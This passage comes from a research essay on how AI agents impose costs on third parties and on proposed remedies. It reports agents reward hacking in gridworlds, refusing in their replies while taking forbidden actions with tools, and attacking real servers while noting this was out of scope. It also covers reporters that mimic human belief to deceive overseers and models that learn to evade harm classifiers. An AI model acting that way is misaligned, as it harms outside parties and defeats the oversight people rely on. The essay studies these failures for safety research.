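The penalty reduced the total number of favours by 7 per 100 tasks, which Choudhury and colleagues present as its drawback. But harmful favours fell by 17 per 100 tasks, so the agents did more safe favours than before. Feedback that identified the cause of a failure reduced harm about as much and led to the largest number of safe favours. Both approaches worked only because somebody had written tests for the absent team.

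When agents were told to edit only what their own task required, favours ended altogether. Bob still finished his own work, but Alice could almost never finish hers while the reviewer was away. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer worked much less well. Alice stopped asking Bob, but he saw her messages to the reviewer and volunteered in 61% of tasks, and the share of favours that did harm hardly changed.

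### Specification, understanding or motivation

When an assistant deletes a whole series instead of one meeting, its instructions or training score may have allowed it, it may not have realised that it was deleting the series, or it may have known that it lacked permission and gone ahead. The record looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A clearer calendar might help an assistant that misread it, where a clearer rule would not, but it won't help one that already knew it was deleting the series.

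One way to separate these explanations is to change the instructions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of small gridworlds. Each world gives the agent a visible reward and also has a hidden score for what the designers want. In a boat race, the boat should complete laps, but the visible reward comes from crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one tile and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

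The researchers hadn't told the models the aim of the race. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Missing instructions therefore explain much of its failure, but not all of it, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length, scored 48 without any instructions. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores. The models were already capable enough to find a rewarding routine quickly, and they settled into it before finding a safer one.

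Good behaviour can come from a misunderstanding too. Another world tests whether an agent resists being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about the highest possible hidden score, but only because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an object to collect and walked into it.

Changing an agent's instructions can also show whether it is unable to do something or not inclined to. When Choudhury and colleagues cut Bob's turns per task from 15 to 4, he stopped doing favours. When they kept the four-turn limit but told him to help if possible, he did favours in 87% of tasks, so the limit had usually left him enough turns to help.

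Other researchers compare what models say with what they do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which models can predict that taking turns would solve a coordination game but then fail to take turns. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studies models that refuse a request in their written reply while carrying out the forbidden action with a tool, which someone reading only the reply would miss.

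Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked inside three open models for the reason. They presented the same office scenario in two ways, asking the model either to judge whether a policy allowed an action or to choose its next action from a list. In some cases the model correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred to take it.

The researchers tested whether the models had lost information about the policy by the time they acted, and found that information about what was allowed was still present. They trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the network's internal activity while the model was judging, then applied it to the activity while the model was choosing an action. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored up to 0.76, 0.84 and 0.88 in the three models.

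Next they altered the model's internal activity directly. A change that strongly pushed the model's judgement towards "block" had only 1% to 4% as much effect on its choice of action as a change designed to influence that choice. Judgement and action seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. One of the models showed an exception that may be useful: when an alteration switched its written verdict between "allow" and "block", its later choice of action also shifted strongly.

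These results bear on the dispute between Barnett and MIRI about whether a model that can identify what people want also has that as its goal. The models had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it. This doesn't show that they had a rival goal, because training may only have failed to connect their judgments to their actions. The experiment also measured which listed action a model rated as more likely, rather than letting it work freely, and it tested only models with 24 to 32 billion parameters.

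Larger systems have also broken limits they knew about. Khursheed and colleagues describe two incidents from 2026 and suggest that rewards for breaking rules may have contributed to both. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Stating the scope more clearly would probably not have helped, because the agents already understood it.

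In the other incident, one of Anthropic's Claude models kept attacking real targets and argued that they were simulated. It may have been sincerely mistaken, or it may have adopted that belief because doing so let it continue the attack, as the models with a constitution did when they argued that their rules didn't apply. One way to find out would be to show the model clear evidence that the targets were real and see whether it stopped.

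## Better representations: naming things in the world and predicting effects

A rule against attacking real companies does nothing for a company that the model has classified as simulated. Any limit on harm protects people only if the agent's picture of the world is right about who they are and what will happen to them. If hᵢ measures how well off person i is, an action a costs that person

lossᵢ(a) = hᵢ(the world without a) − hᵢ(the world with a)

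To use this formula, designers need a measure that refers to the person himself, not to the records that usually show how he is doing. They also need to predict both the world in which the agent acts and the baseline in which it doesn't.

### What a goal points to

*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers a more exact counterpart to Yudkowsky's point 19, that training can at best aim a system at some function of its sense data. The essay treats a person as a reasoner whose model of the world consists mostly of latent variables, which are things she infers instead of observing directly. She infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches her eyes. Almost everything she values is a latent variable. If she cares about the contractor, she wants him to be content, not just to look content on a video call.

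An AI that tries to help a person could aim at her estimate of how well things are going or at how well they are actually going. Wentworth shows how aiming at the estimate can go wrong. Suppose an AI shows the person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of those worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. She notices only if a picture happens to include a news report about mass graves, and then she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

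The system could ask a person to rank its actions instead of pictures, but she would then have to predict the consequences herself, and she can't trace them all. Her beliefs about the world may also be wrong, or she may have no concept of the action, as a premodern thinker had none of genetic engineering. If the system watches what she does instead, it learns nothing from her choices about how much she values the happiness of people those choices never affect.

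To aim at how things actually are, an AI has to know what the latent variables in a person's model of the world stand for. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to those variables. Some may correspond to nothing, since a person can want ghosts to be happy. Others concern people she has never thought about. The AI may predict badly if it uses her model, but its own model may not contain the things she values.

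Concepts that match nothing real, such as ghosts, matter little for externalities. Contractors and train tickets exist, and any good model of office life should include them. Wentworth also expects a concept like "tree" to match something real, because examining one tree tells an observer about others, and even an alien could notice that pattern. A designer who wants to measure externalities also needs harder concepts that depend on how people see their dealings with each other, such as whether a delay counts as an imposition or whether silence amounted to consent.

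### When the agent's model changes

Even a goal that refers to the right things can stop referring to them when the agent learns more. Philosophers and AI researchers call the set of things and states in a model its ontology. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case the goal no longer determines which states are good.

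A designer could avoid this by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people care about what the agent does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U give a value to each state of the old model, and let φ(old state | new state) be the probability that a state of the new model corresponds to a given state of the old one. Then

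value of a new state = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

The software looks for a map φ, and a second map in the opposite direction, that make the two models' behavior match as closely as possible. If the agent translates its situation into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model. Both models should also give the same predictions of what the agent will see.

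In his test, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it models as having four positions. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs of the search matched the two ends to the old ends, and matched the new middle position to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, as hoped.

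If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give that position a value of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. So the map translates a goal position cleanly only if that position looks different from its neighbours. Similarly, a goal about deleted files might carry over to a new model better than one about imposing on people.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It needs a finite list of states and identical sensors and actions in both models, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also needs an original model that a programmer understood well enough to assign the values by hand. A language model learns its ontology from data, so its developers have no such model to start from.

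### The guarded diamond

Developers could instead leave the learned model as it is and ask it questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studied how to train a system to answer truthfully. In their example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond:

1. A network, the predictor, takes the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
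2. People look at predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. A second network learns to predict their judgements.
3. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video should get a good judgement.

The actions can be too complicated for people to follow. One sequence of actions might stop a thief, while another might let him take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. In both cases, the video shows a diamond on its pedestal. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable planner might get around those too.

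Yet the predictor must in some sense represent what really happens. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it has to represent somebody covering the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on easy cases, in which people can tell exactly what happened.

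Two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that. They disagree only when the video would fool people, and the training data contain no such cases because nobody could label them. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it copies those mistakes.

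Christiano and colleagues tried to rule out the human simulator in many ways, and for each one they described a case in which it might fail:

| Proposed fix | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Have somebody tamper with the vault and label the result herself | The reporter simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick that people could think of |
| Use AI assistants to teach the labellers more about the world | Training may give the predictor knowledge more cheaply than research can give it to people |
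| Have people adopt the most accurate model that a search can find | The model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A bigger predictor can take more work to translate, while a simulated human stays the same size |
| Penalise reporters that do a lot of computing | Translation may again cost more, unless the training questions are hard enough for the simulated human |
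| Penalise reporters that rely on the last stages of the prediction | The reporter can answer early, once it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe |

In the last case, a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The tampering settles what people will believe before it is settled whether he will steal anything.

These failures are possible but not necessarily likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want something that still works for AI systems far more capable than people. They wrote in 2021 that researchers hadn't thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches. The table shows that none of its methods comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

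A later Alignment Research Center article, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the same vault example. It aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay, by detecting when something abnormal inside the network produces the reassuring prediction.

A solution would be very useful for externalities because honest answers could reveal costs that no log records, as long as the system foresees them. Suppose the contractor mentioned in an old email that he always books trains early. The assistant might then predict that canceling the meeting would waste his ticket, although nothing in the manager's calendar suggests this. If asked whether anybody would lose money, a direct translator would mention the ticket, whereas a human simulator would mention only what the manager would have noticed. Christiano and colleagues also limit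 the problem to questions with clear answers, which would include whether the contractor will lose his fare but perhaps not whether canceling is unfair to him.

### Natural latents

The direct translator exists only if the predictor's concepts determine the human ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove the conditions under which one reasoner can be sure of this without knowing anything else about the other's concepts.

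Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Everything that connects the two parts goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either one. Given the temperature, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one portion barely helps predict those in the other.

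The central theorem is that any variable meeting the first condition determines any variable meeting the second. A variable that can be read from each of X₁ and X₂ is part of what connects them, so any variable that explains the whole connection must include it.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that fully explains how the two are connected. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since the two are independent once either is known. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

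The results also hold approximately. If εₘ is the error in the mediation condition and εᵣ the error in redundancy, then

uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediating one ≤ εₘ + 2εᵣ

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the worked example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The coin may be biased, and every bias is equally likely. She notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches nearly always agree, so knowing one leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other on average. The tosses are independent once the bias is known, so εₘ is zero. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias can work out the winning side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left.

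A shared meeting is a good candidate for a natural latent. It appears in both the manager's calendar and the contractor's, and if nothing else links the two calendars, the meetings they share explain every match between them. An AI that fully explains those matches must then have some equivalent of "meeting", however strange its other concepts are. The contractor's ticket may be in his email and in the railway's records, so the same argument could apply to a model that covers both. His annoyance is harder to detect in data, so we can conclude much less from the theorem about whether an AI would have an equivalent concept.

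The theorem makes the demanding assumption that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. It also requires natural latents, which many pairs of parts don't have. Even then, it shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell say people would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. The translation could be as long and take as much computation as the one in the fourth row of the diamond table, in which case training might still favour the human simulator. An AI can also have the concept of a meeting without having a goal of preserving meetings.

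### Steering and training with a concept

Practical evidence suggests that different learners, whether people or neural networks, often form matching concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that researchers have successfully merged separately trained networks, and that networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise. A developer could try to find the concept of harm to a third party inside a network and use it directly.

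Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that finding such a concept may be easier than using it. Their classifier could still detect a model's verdict on an action while the model was choosing what to do, but shifting that verdict towards "block" barely changed what the model chose.

Training on the concept creates another difficulty. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to detect expected harm to others in an assistant's internal activity, and takes 3 points off the reward whenever it does:

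| What the assistant does | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the meeting, and the classifier detects the harm | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Asks the contractor first | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cancels the meeting, but with internal activity that the classifier misses | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the penalty, asking scores higher than cancelling openly, but an assistant scores highest if it still does the harm and represents it differently. The training method partly determines how likely this outcome is. If the penalty is only a number in the reward, the network has to find a suitable change in its activity by chance. If the software sends the correction back through the classifier, the correction pushes the activity directly towards whatever lowers the classifier's reading, whether or not the behaviour improves.

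Chen and colleagues measured their classifier's accuracy on models that nobody had trained to lower its reading, so their figures don't show whether it would stay accurate on models trained to do so. A developer can reduce the risk that training makes the classifier inaccurate by using it only to check finished models, not as part of the reward. Some of that risk returns if she keeps retraining until a model passes, because the models that pass will include any that have learned to represent harm in a way the classifier misses.

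### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Reading an agent's own predictions is one way to find out what its actions will do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building the predictions separately and checking every plan against them. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The proposal has three components, each of which would have a particular job in a limit on externalities:

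| Component | General purpose | What a limit on externalities would need |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what follows from an AI's output | Everyone the plan might affect, and how each would fare with and without it |
| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | A measure of each person's loss, a ceiling on it and a tolerated probability of exceeding the ceiling |
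| Verifier | Proves that a plan meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't | A bound that holds for every person in the model |

The limit itself could then be

P(lossᵢ(plan) > L) ≤ δ for every person i

where L is the largest loss that anyone may suffer and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger one. The AI that writes the plans can remain a black box, because the verifier checks the plan and not the AI.

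A safety specification of this kind can include comparisons with what would otherwise have happened, which an ordinary reward can't express in every environment. But it limits harm rather than minimising it. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Minimising harm doesn't fit this aim well, because the agent can always look for a plan that does slightly less harm.

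Measuring loss raises the pointers problem again. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications in eight levels, from no specification to a complete account of what people want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a text in ordinary language, which is roughly how developers now use their written specifications. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks link words such as "harm" to physical states. Level 4 looks like the natural choice for externalities, but it is only as good as those learned links. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm that works in normal situations may fail once a strong planner optimises against it.

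World models have a similar scale. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have fully audited its account of causes and effects, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. By the paper's standard, ordinary testing is too weak for the verifier, which must provide either a proof or a bound that holds after a finite amount of checking.

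People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the plan against every one. This would protect the contractor, but it would also block nearly every cancellation, because anyone might have bought a ticket, and the assistant would have to ask each person first. If the model instead gives a 3% chance that the contractor has bought a ticket and δ is 5%, the assistant can cancel the meeting, and over many such cases a few contractors will lose their fares.

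### Can anyone model the open world?

Critics of the proposal mostly object to the world model, because the world may be too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

The model can include its own uncertainty. If its probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Because the guarantee weakens so quickly, the paper suggests approving an AI for a limited time and then checking again. Anticipating harm that arrives after that period would still require predicting further ahead.

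They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to seize control must have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. This answer is reasonable for that kind of danger but weaker for externalities, because an agent can harm people without being able to predict anything about them. For example, the price-monitoring agent that slowed down another company's service needed no model of that company's customers.

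Finally, they say that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is true, and outsiders can then challenge them. But this is only a reason to prefer the method over its rivals, and doesn't show that anyone can write the model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections from several critics, including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In the online discussion below it, one critic asks how anyone could describe human psychology in a way that is certain to include everything people might do, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. No one in these exchanges, including Dalrymple and colleagues, gives an example of either, and a limit on externalities would need one whenever the harm happens through people's decisions.

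A critic in the same discussion calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". He approves of monitoring the system while it runs, but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs that the model is wrong, with a simpler backup system ready to take over.

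Dickson had described supporters as believing in proofs that complex systems in the physical world would never fail. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. The formula with L and δ is one such specification. Allowing probabilities makes the goal more achievable, but somebody still has to show that they are right.

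In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because errors in what it observes, remembers or evaluates can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it. Software could then check plans in the symbolic version and measure how far that version departs from the predictive model. The paper cites work that has achieved parts of this, but the proposal is still a research programme, not a finished system.

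### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and checking proofs. It also paid six teams to study how specifications could reflect social values. Technical Area 2 covered the machine learning. In June 2025, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed an £18 million call for a single team to lead its second phase.

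ARIA stopped that phase shortly before applications closed. In a November 2025 interview, it said that the last four or five leading AI models had improved so fast that many of the capabilities the team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme put more effort into Technical Area 1 instead.

In 2026, David Dalrymple handed leadership of the programme to Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist. Ammann has since published *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the programme's thesis. ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and it is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also accepting further proposals on a rolling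 basis and expects to fund a small number of them.

In these fields, engineers can often write the world model and the specification themselves, because they only need to model a program or a chip. They could, for example, prove that a calendar tool can change only the entries its user has named, which would turn a frame condition into something a computer enforces. Covering effects on people outside the system, such as the contractor, would require the much larger kind of model that the critics doubt. ARIA dropped the machine-learning phase because it expected the capabilities to come from elsewhere, so its change of direction isn't evidence that such a model is impossible.

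## Better objectives: uncertainty about the goal, ordered constraints and reward design

An assistant that could predict the contractor's loss exactly would still spare him only if its objective gave that loss some weight. Designers can leave him out of the objective as easily as they can leave him out of the records, so several researchers have looked for objectives that still work when the designer has forgotten something.

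### Treating the reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward gives the robot no useful guidance when it later encounters some. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

Inverse reward design has the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it:

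1. Alice writes a reward that works reasonably well in the environment she has in mind.
2. For each goal that she might really have, the robot works out how likely she would have been to write this reward.
3. In a new environment, the robot samples goals that fit the evidence and picks the plan that does best under the least favourable of them.

The second step uses the formula

P(Alice writes r | her real goal is g) ∝ exp(β × V(r, g))

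where V(r, g) is how well a robot following r behaves in the training environment, judged by g, and β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. There was no lava in training, so a goal that penalises lava explains her reward as well as one that ignores it. The robot can't rule out that lava is terrible, so it drives round.

In small gridworlds, robots using this method reliably avoided lava when they had a label for each type of terrain. In a harder test, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava well if Alice's reward used those numbers directly, but it did worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Alice's reward was then no longer a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so it was harder for the robot to infer a reward that fitted her choice and how unsure to be about it.

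The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. It assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, and that Alice's mistakes are random rather than systematic.

Whether this would protect the contractor depends on the practice calendars. Suppose cancelling a meeting at once is worth 10 to the manager but causes outside guests a loss of 3, while asking the guests first is worth 9 and causes them no loss. The assistant initially assigns a 50% chance that guests' losses matter to the designer. The designer then has to choose between a reward that makes the assistant cancel at once and one that makes it ask first, and she chooses the one that makes it cancel.

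If no practice meeting had outside guests, both rewards would have led to the same behaviour, so her choice is no evidence of whether the guests' losses matter to her, and the probability that they do stays at 50%. If guests did appear, then with β = 1 she would have made this choice 73% of the time if their losses didn't matter to her and 12% of the time if they did, so the assistant lowers its estimate of that probability to 14%. She may simply have overlooked the guests, but the method counts her omission as evidence that she doesn't mind. The method therefore helps with harms that were absent from testing, but can make matters worse when a harm was present and went unnoticed.

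### When asking is better than acting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot will often do better to ask its designer than to assume the worst. Assistance games give the robot a reason to ask. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has to infer this from her actions. Its score depends on her actual goal, not on her rating, so it gains nothing by fooling her. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has argued that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

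A small example shows why uncertainty favours asking. The manager writes "clear my Tuesday", and one of the meetings is a review she may have forgotten. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants it cancelled. Cancelling is worth 10 if she wants that and −30 if she doesn't, and interrupting her to ask is worth −1.

- cancel now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- do nothing: 0
- ask, then do as she says: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

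An assistant that was certain she wanted it cancelled would expect 10 from acting and 9 from asking, so it would act. Asking becomes the better choice once the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 30. This is also a weakness, because an assistant that has become confident about the wrong goal stops asking.

Now suppose the 20% risk is that the contractor loses an expensive ticket, and that the manager would care but doesn't know about it, so she will say yes either way. Asking her is then worth 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than acting without asking. Asking the contractor is worth 7, so a good assistant would write to him instead. But if the manager doesn't care what he loses, his ticket isn't part of the shared reward, and the assistant has no reason to contact him. An assistance game is a way to achieve what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment.

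### A test in Minecraft

Researchers had tried assistance games only in tiny settings, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it block by block. The assistant can't see the plan, but it can watch the person and build too. Each correct change earns both of them a point, and each wrong change loses them both a point.

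A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to build nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each position, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search program uses both to compare possible actions. The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They used a simulated builder and then 16 real people, who rated each assistant out of 5:

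| Assistant | Actions the simulated builder took | Share of the house built by the assistant | Rating from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

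This shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but every goal was a house, the person knew exactly what she wanted, and there was no one else to affect. In a test that bears on externalities, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

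Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version for language models. One model plays a user with a task, the assistant talks to it, and another model judges the result against a full description of the task. For coding, the description could include tests the user can't see, so the assistant would score higher by finding bugs the user would miss. A developer could also include other people's interests in the description and hide them from the simulated user. If the description mentions the contractor's ticket and the simulated user doesn't know about it, the assistant scores well only if it finds out about the ticket. This would reward the assistant for looking after people who never give feedback, although someone would have to write those people into the tasks.

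### What behaviour can't reveal

An assistant that infers goals from behaviour has to assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the assistant can't learn this assumption from behaviour alone. A person's actions depend on both what she wants and how she plans, and many combinations of the two lead to exactly the same actions.

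Suppose the manager often cancels meetings without checking whether guests have already travelled. She may not mind their losses, or she may mind and forget to check. Observing her in more situations doesn't settle it, because any new action could also be a choice or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either, because simplicity can't separate the true combination of preferences and mistakes from others that would lead the assistant to do very badly by her standards. The assistant needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation can't provide. One might be that when people apologise for something, they didn't want it to happen.

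In the Minecraft experiments, the researchers gave five people plans for houses and recorded them building. Because the researchers knew what each person was trying to build, they could learn how people's actions relate to their goals. Nobody has a similar record of what the manager wants in the rest of life.

People make good assumptions about each other all the time, and a language model has read many examples. The theorem doesn't show that such assumptions are hard to find. But the ambiguity matters more for externalities than for most goals, because people often neglect strangers without meaning them harm, and an assistant that mistakes the manager's neglect for a preference will copy it.

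### Limits that come before the reward

A designer who doesn't want to infer how much outsiders matter can decide it in advance, by placing a limit on harm ahead of the task. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, describes a simple form, modelled on a company whose legal department can veto a profitable plan:

1. The system lists every action it could take.
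2. A separate program removes the illegal ones.
3. The system predicts the reward for each remaining action and takes the one with the highest.

If the system chooses advertisements, for example, the program might remove gambling advertisements whenever the viewer is a child. Holtman would have programmers and lawyers translate the relevant laws into rules by hand. He says that companies routinely use such systems, and that machine-learning researchers overlook them because writing the rules is unfashionable.

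Aran Nayebi's 2025 proposal extends this idea from a single filter to a ranked set of objectives, one of which is low impact. Such rankings are attractive because no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one.

How well this works depends on the details of the ranking. Suppose the assistant has three plans:

| Plan | Value of the task | Hours that outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
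| Cancel at once | 10 | 4 |
| Ask first | 8 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If low impact strictly outranks the task, the assistant does nothing. With a limit of one hour, it can't cancel at once, so it asks first. It also asks first under a penalty of 1 per hour, because cancelling at once is then worth 6, asking first 7.5 and doing nothing 0. But if both task values rise tenfold, cancelling at once is worth 96 under the penalty and asking first 79.5, so the assistant cancels. With the limit, it still asks first. That is helpful if the task's value has risen because of a flaw in the score, but not if the manager is cancelling because the building is on fire.

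The guarantee also depends on accurate scores. Under a strict ranking, an error of a few seconds in the estimate of lost time can decide between two plans, however different they are for the manager. A tolerance for small differences prevents this. Designers can produce the ranking with a weighted sum if the task has a maximum value and every breach has a minimum size. With a maximum of 100 and a smallest breach of 1, any weight above 100 on breaches is enough. If breaches can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough, which is why a single reward generally can't represent strict priorities.

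A limit has an advantage over learning from the user when the people affected give no feedback. Children don't have to complain about gambling adverts, for example, because legislators have already considered their interests. But a limit covers only the kinds of harm that somebody has written into it, and it does nothing about harms too small to breach it. If one plan takes 0.9 hours of the contractor's time and another takes 0.1, the assistant picks whichever suits the manager better.

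### Rewards that still apply when nobody finds out

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues that the main problem is the kinds of reward people have considered. In 2025 he called for a field of reward function design. The reward function is a tiny part of a program but largely determines what the agent does. A program that learns board games becomes very good at losing if it gets +1 for losing and −1 for winning. Yet Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

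He expects ordinary rewards to produce ruthless agents because these rewards depend only on what can be observed from outside, so a penalty for stealing in practice punishes only getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 2 by harming a stranger and loses 10 if anyone notices. If people notice one time in ten, the agent gains 2 − 1 = 1 on average, and it gains more as it gets better at hiding the harm. If it keeps learning while it works, each undetected harm reinforces the behavior.

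Byrnes exempts today's language models from much of this. He thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating human writing, and so pick up ordinary decency. He worries about future agents that learn almost entirely from rewards, and about language models to the extent that developers train them that way. Richard Sutton and David Silver, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, have argued for agents that learn mainly from experience. As Byrnes understands their plan, user feedback would adjust how the reward weighs various measurements of the world. He replies that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting leads to a ruthless agent.

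His evidence that better rewards exist comes from people. In his account, the human brain also learns from rewards, such as food and the absence of pain, yet most people don't harm a friend as soon as she leaves the room. He suggests this explanation:

1. Simple circuits in the brain respond to faces, voices and other signs that a person is present.
2. These responses train another part of the brain to recognise when somebody is happy or suffering.
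3. That part learns only when people are actually present, but it also responds to thoughts about people who are absent.
4. The thought that somebody is suffering is therefore unpleasant in itself, even if nobody will ever find out who caused it.

The third step prevents the concern from fading. If the brain kept learning while the friend was away, it would learn that harming her then had no unpleasant result. In the stranger example, suppose the agent also loses 3 whenever it believes it has harmed someone. Its average payoff from the harm falls from 1 to −2, and hiding the harm better can't raise it above −1.

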